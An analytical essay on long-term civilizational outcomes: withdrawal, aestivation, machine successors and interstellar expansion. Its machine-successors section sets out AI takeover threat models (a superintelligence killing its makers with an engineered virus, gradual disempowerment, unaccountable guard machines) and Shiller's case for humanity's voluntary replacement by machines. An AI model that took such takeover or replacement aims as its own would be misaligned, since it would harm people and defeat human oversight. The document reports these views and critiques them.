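Smart extrapolates from a trend towards density and miniaturisation. A human body, for example, uses about 7,000 times as much power per kilogram as the Sun gives off, and a modern phone outperforms computers that once filled a room. If each advance fits more activity into less space, the trend points towards the densest objects that physics allows. But it would have to continue much further. Turning the Earth into a black hole would require squeezing it into a ball less than two centimetres across.

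Smaller parts do not imply a smaller civilization either. As engineers shrank transistors, people built more computers, and more mines and power stations to supply them. A civilization could fill every star system it reached with microscopic machines.

Smart's other argument compares the universe to a growing organism. Identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages, and he suggests that civilizations do too. Those that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", which are rare late in the life of any developing system. But organisms develop predictably because those that developed badly left fewer descendants. Universes would need a similar history of reproduction and selection for the comparison to work. Smart mentions the idea that black holes produce new universes, but nobody has observed this.

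He gives several reasons why a civilization might want to live near a black hole, some based on established physics. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release 6 percent or more of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7 percent for hydrogen fusing in a star. Clocks near a black hole also run slowly, so people there would see the outside universe speed up. To slow their clocks a thousandfold, they would need to hover above the edge of a non-rotating hole at a height of about a millionth of its radius. In a later article for Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, Smart says that civilizations in such places might seem to meet one another almost at once and could compare what they had learned.

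Slow clocks would not give them extra computation, though, and would make defence harder. An enemy further out would have a thousand years to prepare while one year passed for the inhabitants at that height.

According to general relativity, nothing that crosses the edge of a black hole can return. But the theory also implies that anything entering a non-rotating black hole soon reaches the centre, where gravity destroys it. In a hole a billion times as massive as the Sun, this takes at most about four hours. Unless unknown physics provides a way into another universe, a civilization that crossed the edge would go extinct. A civilization could survive just outside the edge, but it would still be able to leave.

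Smart predicts that stray radio signals from each civilization should stop once it begins to transcend, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilizations are older. Astronomers cannot yet test either prediction because they have not confirmed any alien signal or any life beyond Earth. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, argues that we cannot detect advanced aliens because they have transcended. However, we would also detect none if none had ever existed.

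### Waiting for a colder universe

Some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot season. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilizations do the same. Under their aestivation hypothesis, early civilizations have already spread across large regions and secured the raw materials there. They are now sleeping until the universe cools, because computation will then take less energy.

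The argument uses Landauer's principle, a result in the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer can in principle perform most operations without erasing anything. It must still erase bits to correct errors and to create blank memory, so no civilization can avoid the cost completely.

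The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and it cools as the universe expands. If dark energy stays constant, the temperature will stop falling in roughly a trillion years, at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation associated with the cosmic horizon.

| | Temperature | Least energy to erase one bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |
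| Far future | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

The gain is the ratio of the two temperatures, 3/(2.67 × 10⁻³⁰), or about 10³⁰. A civilization could therefore do more computation by converting the Earth's mass into energy in the far future than by converting the entire observable universe today. Waiting longer would bring no further gain, so the sleepers would then have a reason to wake, whereas Dyson's creature would hibernate periodically for as long as it existed.

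No active civilization could come close to the upper limit of 10³⁰, because its computers would generate heat. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would stay at about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin even if it used only one watt, which would limit its gain over today to about 10¹¹. To approach 10³⁰, it would have to run on about 10⁻⁷⁵ watts and wait 10¹⁷ years after each erasure for the heat to escape. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. The background will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and the gain would still be about 300 million.

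Long dormancy would be counterproductive if most of a civilization's raw materials disappeared during it. Stars turn less than a thousandth of their mass into light, so a civilization that could convert any mass into energy might accept that loss. But collisions between galaxies throw matter into deep space, and cosmic expansion carries whole clusters out of reach. Sleepers who wanted to keep as much mass as possible would have to prevent these losses on a scale that astronomers could see. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers near us either care little about matter beyond their own region or do not mind losing contact with distant parts of their civilization. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the hypothesis, calls the lack of visible upkeep a problem, since even a sleeping civilization should have automatic machines gathering gas and stopping stars from drifting away.

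### Whether a civilization has to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization could do the same computation now. When a computer erases a bit, it moves entropy, or disorder, out of its memory. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this entropy must end up in the background radiation, and that moving it there takes less energy as the radiation cools. But any system that is not yet at maximum disorder can also absorb entropy. Its remaining capacity is called negentropy, and one bit of it is enough to erase one bit of memory at any time.

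Suppose a civilization has two blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and each takes one joule to warm by one degree. An engine running on the temperature difference can erase bits and put their entropy into the colder block until both blocks reach 250 kelvin. The maximum number of bits it can erase is

N = ln(250²/(400 × 100))/(k ln 2),

or about 4.7 × 10²². The background temperature does not appear in the calculation, so the blocks would be worth no more in a trillion years. The universe today is full of such differences, including hot stars surrounded by cold space. Stars that burn unattended use up some of that negentropy, so a civilization that slept and let them shine would be wasting what it meant to save.

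Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would help under two conditions. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach, so that nothing wastes negentropy, and it must already have used up every difference within that matter, leaving only the temperature difference between the matter and the colder background. If the matter were at 10 kelvin and the background cooled from 3 kelvin to 1, a civilization that waited could erase about six times as many bits as one that started immediately. Even then, a civilization with spare matter could build an insulated box, trap some background radiation inside, and put entropy there without waiting.

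Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the original argument fairly, and he and his co-authors do not seem to have published a rebuttal. Their article acknowledges that a civilization could erase information by using up a resource other than energy, such as an ordered collection of spinning particles, but assumes that making one would take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues point out that ordered systems are abundant in nature. Sandberg and his co-authors also note that the largest black holes are now much colder than the background radiation and might absorb waste heat. A black hole with a billion times the Sun's mass would remain colder for another 520 billion years.

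The reply therefore removes the main reason to sleep now, although a civilization might still wait after using up everything else. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model simplifies the expansion of the universe, and that a more realistic one might remove even this later reason to wait. They add that computers waste less when they run slowly, which is a reason to think slowly but not to stop. Their argument implies that a civilization should seize as much matter as it can before it rests, which would make it easier to see.

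### Whether one exception ends a withdrawal

Withdrawal can explain why the galaxy looks empty only if almost every civilization withdraws. If 1,000 civilizations had arisen and each had a 99 percent chance of withdrawing, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) raises this objection to any explanation that relies on all aliens behaving alike. It also finds that we know so little about the origin of life and intelligence that being alone in the observable universe would not be surprising. In that case the silence needs no special explanation, and the three proposals lose most of their motivation.

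Permanence is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it doesn't require every civilization to withdraw. If 990 of the 1,000 civilizations withdrew, the other ten might fill the sky with signals, but the 990 could still stay withdrawn forever. The risk to permanence is that some members of a withdrawn civilization go back out. Even a small group of dissenters could multiply until it filled all the territory that the others had abandoned. A state in which every member has withdrawn would end the day the dissenters left, while one in which most members have withdrawn might last until the dissenters became the majority or switched off the others' power.

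Miller thinks such exceptions will appear and win. Smart thinks they will be rare, but a single group that reproduces is enough. Sandberg and colleagues recognise the problem and propose that, before going dormant, a civilization would leave machines to guard its territory. The machines would stop members from starting early, keep out invaders, and prevent young civilizations from wasting resources, for example by banning self-copying probes.

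The guards could last a very long time without attracting attention, because a system that slowly adds backup copies has some chance of surviving forever. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed by accident each century, and the survivors replace any that are lost. If the system keeps three copies for the first 10 centuries, five until century 100, seven until century 1,000, and two more for each further tenfold increase in time, the chance that at least one copy always survives is about 99 percent. After a million years, it would have only nine copies. As with a world authority's records, this works only if no single event can destroy them all.

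A civilization with such guards would not have withdrawn completely. While its members slept, machines would hold a monopoly of force over their territory, making the civilization a singleton that did very little. This would last only while the machines stayed loyal, and the sleepers could not correct them.

### Sleepers who intend to wake

Dormancy planned to last 270 billion years could meet the million-year standard if the guards and alarms were reliable enough. It would not meet a trillion-year standard, because the sleepers would have woken as planned.

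The chance of waking would be close to zero for almost all of the dormant period and close to one at the end. A Markov chain could represent this only with extra states that recorded how long the civilization had been dormant.

Dormancy could become permanent by accident if the machinery meant to wake the sleepers failed beyond repair, even though the stored minds might remain intact for a while. Keeping this risk below 1 percent over a trillion years would require an annual chance of failure of no more than about one in 100 trillion. That is a million times lower than the annual chance allowed for the same risk over a million years.

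If the chance of failure were instead 1 in 100 billion per year, the sleepers would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of waking after a trillion years. A civilization that cared only about expected computation would accept those odds for a 10³⁰-fold gain, and even for a 300-million-fold gain. If Bennett and colleagues are right that waiting brings no such gain while other resources remain, it would do better to stay awake.

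## Machine successors

A civilization could consist entirely of machines, either because its members had uploaded their minds to computers or because machines had replaced them. Writers call such a civilization postbiological. Some regard it as the extinction of its makers, some as their continuation, and others as a separate condition.

### Descendants or replacements

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, predicted that robots would reason like people by about 2040. He thought we could then say either that humanity had produced "a worthy successor" or that it had transformed itself. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, described machines that learn our skills and share our goals as "children of our minds". On this view, a machine is our descendant because of what it inherits from us, whatever it is made of. A machine that inherited none of our goals would have a much weaker claim to being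 our descendant.

The table shows why people can agree about what would happen and still disagree about whether humanity had ended.

| Outcome | Biological humans | Intelligence from Earth | Conscious beings other than animals | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People replace their bodies and brains with machinery, part by part | Gone | Survives | Survive, if the process preserves consciousness | Survives, if the results still count as human |
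| People build happier machines and stop having children | Gone | Survives | Survive, if machines can be conscious | Gone |
| Machines that feel nothing kill everyone | Gone | Survives | Gone | Gone |
| Machines run the world and look after people | Survive | Survives | Survive | Gone |

Intelligence from Earth survives in every row, so a definition of extinction based only on whether it survives treats a massacre the same as a peaceful handover. In the last row, humans have not died out, but they no longer decide their own future. According to The Futurist (1999), Moravec thought they might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

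### Why old civilizations might be machines

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) argues that if there is much intelligence in the universe, most of it is probably postbiological. Stars like the Sun are old enough for intelligence to have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago, and technology changes much faster than genes. Dick also proposes the Intelligence Principle, that a society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or will refuse at its own peril. He expects a technological civilization to stay biological for about a century, to mix biology with machinery for the next several centuries, and to be postbiological after a thousand years. If machine civilizations last a billion years, only about one civilization in a million is biological at any given time.

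This conclusion can hold even if few civilizations make the transition. Suppose civilizations arise at a steady rate, 99 percent die out after a thousand years, and the other 1 percent become machines that last a billion years. About one in 10,000 existing civilizations would then be biological. But if those machines lasted only 100,000 years, about half would be biological. The argument therefore depends mainly on how long machine civilizations last, which nobody knows.

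Dick admits there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve and that he is extrapolating from current trends. His principle is most convincing where societies compete. A world authority without rivals could ban advanced machines at little risk to itself, but it would have to maintain the ban for as long as it wanted to stay biological.

### Whether people should step aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own replacement by machines. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of ours, including consciousness, but without our vices. Most people think it would be wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice also changed who was born. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should make a small sacrifice to make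 future generations much better off. He concludes that if machines could live much better lives on the same resources, we should let humanity die out gradually and give them those resources. He rules out force and does not claim that people have a duty to do this.

Shiller considers three objections to replacing humans with machines. The first is that hardship may give human lives depth, but designers could give machines as much hardship as was good for them. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead. Shiller expects building new minds to be easier than repairing existing bodies, and perfected humans would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that machines could be more diverse, and that small human communities could preserve the species anyway. If preserving the species would take so few resources, his argument supports a much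 smaller human population better than it supports extinction.

Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious. If we wrongly believed that our machine successors were conscious, the result might be what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children" (cited in Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). Bostrom thought competition might produce such a civilization, which would have no experience but could look exactly like Shiller's utopia from outside.

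If machine lives would be ten times as good as human ones, replacing humans has the higher expected value as long as the machines have more than a 10 percent chance of being conscious. But people could study the question first. A thousand years of research would take up only 0.1 percent of a million-year future, so even someone who accepts Shiller's reasoning has a strong reason to wait.

### Merger, handover and takeover

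In a merger, people gradually become machines. Moravec thought it would probably be possible to replace every part of a person's body and brain while preserving the person. He proposed requiring anyone who wanted to go far beyond human limits to give up the vote and a guaranteed income, accept a severance payment and leave Earth. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, doubts that advanced machines would see any long-term advantage in merging with bodies that need so much maintenance. People might still choose to merge for their own benefit.

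In a planned handover, people give machines their work and perhaps their authority. Moravec imagined robot companies doing all essential work while human voters taxed the companies to pay everyone a pension. Engineers would build the law into each company's software, and the companies would suppress any company that broke it. People would stop working but still govern. Shiller's proposal goes further, because it would eventually leave no human voters.

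In a takeover, machines whose aims differ from those of humans seize control. Garrett suggests that a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance and kill them with an engineered virus. A takeover would leave no human in charge, unlike a coup in which a small group uses AI to gain power.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently even if no machine rebelled. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy, and do the work that institutions need. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of national output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for one another. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose to firms that use machines. Most people then lose their main source of income, and with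 it their influence over what firms produce.

In discussing concentrated power, Hadshar warns that governments would have less reason to look after people once AI companies paid most of the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and often give citizens less say.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that destroys every community that holds it eventually disappears, but machines could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early sign of culture that suits machines. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave like it. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because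 machines reproduce it easily.

A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support people without jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. This is essentially Moravec's pension scheme. He expected the vote to protect the pension, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue but matter less. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

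People could lose economic power without becoming poor. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of income fell from 100 to 2 percent, people would be twice as rich but would control only 2 percent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the price of land rose tenfold over the same period, people could afford only a fifth as much land as before. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer reliably afford necessities such as food and energy.

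*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Opponents might therefore never find an obvious moment to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume that AI keeps advancing uninterrupted while people lose influence. One reason to question this assumption is that mass unemployment would give voters a strong motive to interrupt AI development while their votes still counted.

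Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that did not. They think people can still intervene, for example by limiting what AI systems may own or by building AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They identify a mechanism but do not estimate how likely it is to prevail.

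In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, resource depletion or war. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to a loss of control between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. Both his estimate and Hinton's far lower one, 10 percent within a decade, are personal judgements.

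### One label for many conditions

The term "machine civilization" describes what a civilization's members are made of, but not how they live. Moravec expected those who left Earth to form a competitive ecology in which stronger minds absorbed weaker ones. A single superintelligence could instead govern everything as a singleton. Either kind of civilization could expand or stay at home, and its members might or might not be conscious. These three distinctions alone give eight possible conditions, and a civilization could move among them while still consisting of machines.

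Even the loss of consciousness might be reversible. Machines that felt nothing could still aim to create happy beings, and might later discover how. Without that aim, they would have no reason to bring consciousness back.

Machines could also recreate biological humans from stored genomes. The civilization would still be postbiological by Dick's definition if most of its intelligence remained artificial. Dick allows that something else might eventually replace AI, but a return to mostly biological intelligence would contradict his Intelligence Principle. If he is right, a postbiological civilization could leave that condition only through extinction or a transition to whatever might come after AI.

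### What would be permanent

People would find it hard to regain control because the new institutions could survive without serving them. Past governments and economies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they ran on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a machine economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence. Machines might also predict a revolt and prevent it.

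Still, people who survived would have some chance of recovering control. Rival machines might seek human allies, or people might enhance themselves until they could compete. Some event might also disable the machines but spare the people. If such events occurred once every five million years on average, the chance of one within a million years would be about 18 percent, well above the 1 percent standard. The loss of control is much more likely to be permanent if people have died out, since only machines could then bring them back.

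A dominant machine could protect its aims with error-corrected records and regular resets, as a world authority might. Moravec expected the aims of competing machines to change. He imagined that each machine would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles, and that machines with the most successful constitutions would spread. If a constitution changed once every 10,000 years and each change left 99 percent of it intact, only about 37 percent of the original would remain after a million years. Companies that moved into space would also rewrite themselves without human voters to guide them, so the laws engineers had built into them would gradually weaken.

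The first machines to replace people might be replaced in turn. If firms that refuse to delegate to machines lose to firms that do, machines that refuse to delegate to newer models should lose too. Humans could therefore remain powerless forever while control passed through a succession of machines with different aims. Only an authority that could stop this competition, or territory nobody could conquer, would give any one set of aims a good chance of lasting.

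### Whether AI ends civilizations before they spread

Garrett suggests that AI may be a "Great Filter", a barrier that stops almost all civilizations from becoming widespread. He expects AI to advance much faster than the ability to settle other planets, so a civilization would face its most dangerous technology while it still lived on one world. He estimates that a civilization typically sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. To calculate how many should exist at once, he uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which communicating civilizations arise by how long they last. With optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, one arises in our galaxy every century, so

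N = 0.01 × L,

where L is the average lifetime in years. This gives only one or two civilizations at a time, few enough for our searches to have missed them.

A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards. Garrett says that a postbiological civilization would be especially well suited to space travel, and he takes the lack of any visible galaxy-spanning civilization as further evidence of a filter. Such a filter would have to stop machines too. A nuclear war started by military AI might destroy both makers and machines, but an engineered virus would spare the machines.

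Like withdrawal, the filter could explain the silence only if it had almost no exceptions. If one civilization arose per century, 40 million would have arisen in the past four billion years. Even if each had only a 1 in 40 million chance of leaving machines that spread, the chance that none did would be only about 37 percent. Garrett acknowledges that biologists estimate that life and intelligence arise far less often. Such low rates could explain the silence without a filter.

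Machines might also spread without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once AI can run its own industry, it is hard to explain why a civilization would not send out at least some quiet probes or archives. Whether expansion is rational depends on a machine's goals, and preserving knowledge or reducing its risk of destruction would each be a good reason to spread. The paper therefore disputes a suggestion that rational machines would stay at home because they lacked the human desire for prestige.

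The L in Garrett's calculation measures only how long a civilization sends detectable radio signals. Dick thinks machines more than a thousand years old would be unlikely to signal to beings like us, so a civilization could stop sending them after 200 years and continue to exist for billions more.

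## Expansion through space

A civilization of people or machines would be hardest to destroy once it had spread to many star systems. One candidate end state is therefore an expanding civilization, which has advanced technology and founds new settlements faster than it loses old ones. A settlement counts only if it could survive without the others. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, likewise defines colonizing space as creating self-sustaining colonies. Bases that needed supplies from Earth would fail soon after Earth did, however many there were.

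### Why numbers protect

In a birth-death process, each member of a population produces new members and dies at random, at fixed average rates. Suppose settlements found others twice as often as they fail, for example if each founds a new one every 500 years on average and lasts 1,000 years on average. A lone settlement then has a 1/3 chance of failing before it founds another.

Let *q* be the probability that a line begun by one settlement eventually dies out. If the settlement founds a second one, the line dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². So

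q = 1/3 + (2/3)q².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The probability that the line has already died out starts at zero and rises over time toward the smaller solution, so the chance that the line eventually dies out is 1/2. If ten settlements each begin an independent line, the chance that all ten lines die out is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

More generally, *q* is the failure rate divided by the founding rate when foundings are more frequent than failures. If foundings were only 10 percent more frequent, a civilization that began with one settlement would die out 91 percent of the time, but one that began with 100 would die out about once in 14,000 times. Most of the danger comes early, because as settlements multiply, the risk of losing them all falls fast enough to keep the total hazard finite. If foundings were no more frequent than failures, extinction would be certain from any starting number.

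Settlements cannot multiply like this forever. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually outpaces. In the model, a fixed limit on the number of settlements makes extinction certain again, but it may take a very long time. If there were room for only 100 settlements, and attempts to settle an occupied site failed, a civilization with the rates above would last about 120 million times as long as a typical settlement. If a typical settlement lasted 1,000 years, the civilization would last about 120 billion years.

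In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo guesses that a civilization with three to five colonies would be about as secure as it would ever get. With the rates above, a civilization with four settlements would still have a 1 in 16 chance of dying out. If settlements were founded ten times as often as they failed, that chance would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the guess would be more plausible.

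### Disasters that reach every settlement

These calculations assume that settlements fail independently. Suppose that a disaster that destroys all of them at once also occurs, on average, every 50 million years. The chance of avoiding it is 98 percent over a million years, but only about two in a billion over a billion years. Extinction is eventually certain, however many settlements there are.

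A disaster that spared even a few settlements would be much less dangerous. At the rates above, the number of settlements grows a hundredfold in about 4,600 years, so a civilization could keep recovering from disasters that each destroyed 99 percent of its settlements, as long as they came more than 4,600 years apart on average.

| Possible disaster | How it could reach every settlement | What distance does |
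|---|---|---|
| War | Attackers send ships or projectiles to each one | Makes attacks slower and more expensive, and makes targets harder to locate |
| Hostile machines | They copy themselves at each stop, or send harmful software by radio | Delays them but may not weaken them |
| Shared flaw | Each settlement inherits it from its founders | Nothing, unless early victims can warn the others |
| Vacuum decay | A bubble of altered space grows at almost the speed of light | Nothing, except for settlements so far away that cosmic expansion keeps them out of reach |

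An attacker 10,000 light-years behind the frontier would see the settlements there as they were 10,000 years earlier. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would take another 20,000 years to arrive, and by then the settlers might have moved on or founded many more settlements.

Hostile machines that copied themselves could follow the settlers indefinitely, but would catch the frontier only if they spread faster than it did.

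Distance between settlements gives the least protection against a flaw they all share. If some invention gave each of 1,000 settlements an independent 90 percent chance of destroying itself, about 100 would survive. If they all used the same design, and it had a 90 percent chance of being fatal, there would be a 90 percent chance that none survived.

Arepo treats interstellar civilizations as secure partly because technologies that could destroy them would have had hundreds or thousands of years to do so already. Surviving that long is good evidence against frequent disasters but not against rare ones.

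If dark energy stays constant, clusters of galaxies will eventually be too far apart for any ship or signal to cross between them. If a civilization had settled several clusters by then, no later war, machine or bubble of vacuum decay that started in one cluster could reach the others, so only a flaw the settlements already shared could destroy them all.

### Grabby aliens

If other civilizations also expand, they will eventually meet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues model what they call grabby civilizations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). These spread in all directions at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and disappear only if other grabby civilizations displace them. No new grabby civilization can arise in a region that another already controls.

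The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Hanson and colleagues assume, as Carter did, that evolution must complete several unlikely steps, so the chance that advanced life has arisen somewhere by time *t* grows as tⁿ, where *n* depends mainly on the number of steps. If *n* is 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer, so most advanced life should arise far in the future. Grabby civilizations would explain our early date because, if they will soon fill the universe, species like ours can appear only before they arrive.

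| Quantity in the model | Evidence used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The power *n* | Timing of major events in the history of life on Earth | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How soon grabby civilizations arise | Humanity's date, treated as typical of when they begin | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | We see no alien regions in the sky | Over half the speed of light |

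The speed estimate depends on how much warning we would have. Ignoring cosmic expansion, if a civilization set out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 percent of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years of warning. Fast expanders are therefore more likely than slow ones to remain unseen until shortly before they arrive.

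With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. These numbers come from fitting a simple model to our own history, since nobody has observed a grabby civilization. They also depend on planets around small, long-lived stars being able to support advanced life, which some astronomers doubt.

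Hanson and colleagues do not try to predict whether two grabby civilizations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border. The estimates of the civilizations' final size assume that both stop expanding and keep the territory they hold, which would resemble a frozen division of star systems on a much larger scale.

The model also assumes that each settled region will remain under the control of some grabby civilization forever, though not necessarily the one that settled it. It therefore cannot show that expansion is permanent. Hanson and colleagues support the assumption by observing that uncoordinated local setbacks rarely stop a process from spreading over very large distances. The birth-death model supports the same conclusion if no disaster reaches everyone.

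### The race at the frontier

Settlers might compete with one another for empty star systems long before they met aliens. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) asks what kind of settlers would lead such an expansion. Hanson assumed that settlements have different aims and can act on them, and that whoever reaches an empty system first can keep it.

Suppose each frontier settlement founded more than one new settlement on average. Some settlers could then trade part of that surplus for speed, by launching earlier or by building fewer but faster ships. They would reach the next empty systems first and become the new frontier. The process would stop only when there was no surplus left to trade. At the very front, each settlement might launch a thousand ships, of which on average only one would found a new settlement.

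The birth-death calculation implies that any single line of settlements that stayed at the front would eventually die out, because it would found only just enough new settlements to replace those it lost. The civilization would survive because settlements that fell behind the front could multiply.

Settlers would also put a lot of resources into making their ships tougher. If only one ordinary ship in a trillion survived a journey, halving the risk of loss per light-year would raise the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again would raise it to one in a thousand.

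Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers would use whatever supported rapid growth and ignore the rest. Those left behind would hurry to catch up instead of building stable, long-lasting societies. But slower waves of settlers with different values might follow and use what the first wave had left. Hanson says his analysis largely neglects this possibility.

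*Space races* points out that journeys in Hanson's model are short, so selection has many generations in which to act. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 20 light-years would take about 5,000 generations. Longer journeys would mean far fewer generations, so the original settlers' values might survive.

Hanson (2008) says that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. An authority that controlled every launch could prevent a race, but it would have to act before the first independent ships left, because it might never catch them.

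### Limits on growth and energy

Expansion might also fail because growth cannot continue. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by whether they used all the power available from a planet, a star or a galaxy, and assumed that energy use would grow by 1 percent a year. At that rate, a civilization that used all the output of its star would need the output of a galaxy about 2,300 years later. A civilization starting from the Sun could not reach all of our galaxy in that time, because even light takes more than 70,000 years to get from the Sun to the far side.

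Waste heat would become a problem much sooner. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 percent annual growth in energy use would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years, whatever the energy source.

Both limits apply to growth in energy use, but a civilization may not need that growth to spread. In 2025, Haqq-Misra and colleagues compared energy use in their ten scenarios with spatial reach, the radius of the region from which a civilization can obtain resources, and found that reach grew faster. In Out of Eden, for example, energy use is about three times today's, but the radius is about three million times as large. Even in Deus Ex Machina, the only scenario with energy growth close to Kardashev's 1 percent, energy use rises about 17,000-fold while the radius again grows three million-fold. Two scenarios differ in that their civilizations stay on Earth and use less energy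 than we do.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that this pattern may reflect how they built the scenarios. All ten preserve humans as a single species and keep Earth's biosphere, so any civilization that uses much more energy has to release its waste heat away from Earth. A civilization could also reach far into space without founding many independent settlements, since robots could mine distant asteroids for people who all lived on Earth. The result shows that a civilization could expand without rapid growth in energy use, but not that its settlements would survive on their own.

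### Settlements that diverge and fight

Deudney worries that colonies would grow apart from Earth and attack it, but they might also attack one another. In a Nautilus essay inspired by Deudney's work, the philosopher Torres concludes that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. Drawing on evolutionary biology and theories of international relations, Torres argues that isolated settlers might evolve into different species with little sympathy for one another, and that without a common authority, each would have reason to fear an attack even if none wanted war.

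A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that planners should consider the risk of enormous suffering. But it calls Torres's picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking it too seriously might delay or prevent a good future in space.

War could end an expanding civilization only by destroying settlements faster than the survivors founded new ones. This is easiest to imagine while all the settlements are in one solar system, where weapons could reach them within months or years. At the rates used above, wars across many star systems would have to at least double the failure rate and keep it there. The winners would also survive unless they destroyed themselves. Deudney and Torres therefore give good reasons to worry about the first few colonies and about how later settlers would live, but weaker reasons to expect everyone to die.

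### Why we see no expanding civilizations

If expansion were easy and common, we might expect to see signs of it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe a search of infrared satellite data that found no galaxies giving off large amounts of waste heat from technology. However, a civilization could have escaped notice by releasing its heat at much lower temperatures.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that the lack of a visible frontier is evidence against conspicuous expansion, but does not rule out machines that spread quietly. It recommends searching for artefacts as well as enormous energy use. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that in the two scenarios with the widest reach, Earth's atmosphere would look the same as it did before farming began, so a telescope that studied only the atmosphere would find no sign of technology.

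Another explanation is that civilizations are common but almost never expand, which would make our own expansion less likely. Under the middle estimates of Hanson and colleagues, we should expect even one other civilization to have arisen in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 civilizations become grabby. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of expanding should therefore expect that no other civilization arose in our galaxy before us.

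The absence of visible alien civilizations is evidence about how often expansion begins, but much weaker evidence about how long it would last. The exception would be if many civilizations had begun to expand and then died out, because we might then find their ruins.

### What would persist

Growth would stop when a civilization met its neighbours or ran out of reachable territory. After that, its settlements would need to found new ones only fast enough to replace their losses. The civilization's wide dispersal might last, and it protects the existence of descendants.

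The settlers' values and institutions would be much less secure. If each new settlement had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping its founders' institutions, a line of settlements that crossed the galaxy in 5,000 steps would have about a 0.7 percent chance of keeping the original institutions. Competition at the frontier could make the changes larger by favoring settlers who cared most about speed.

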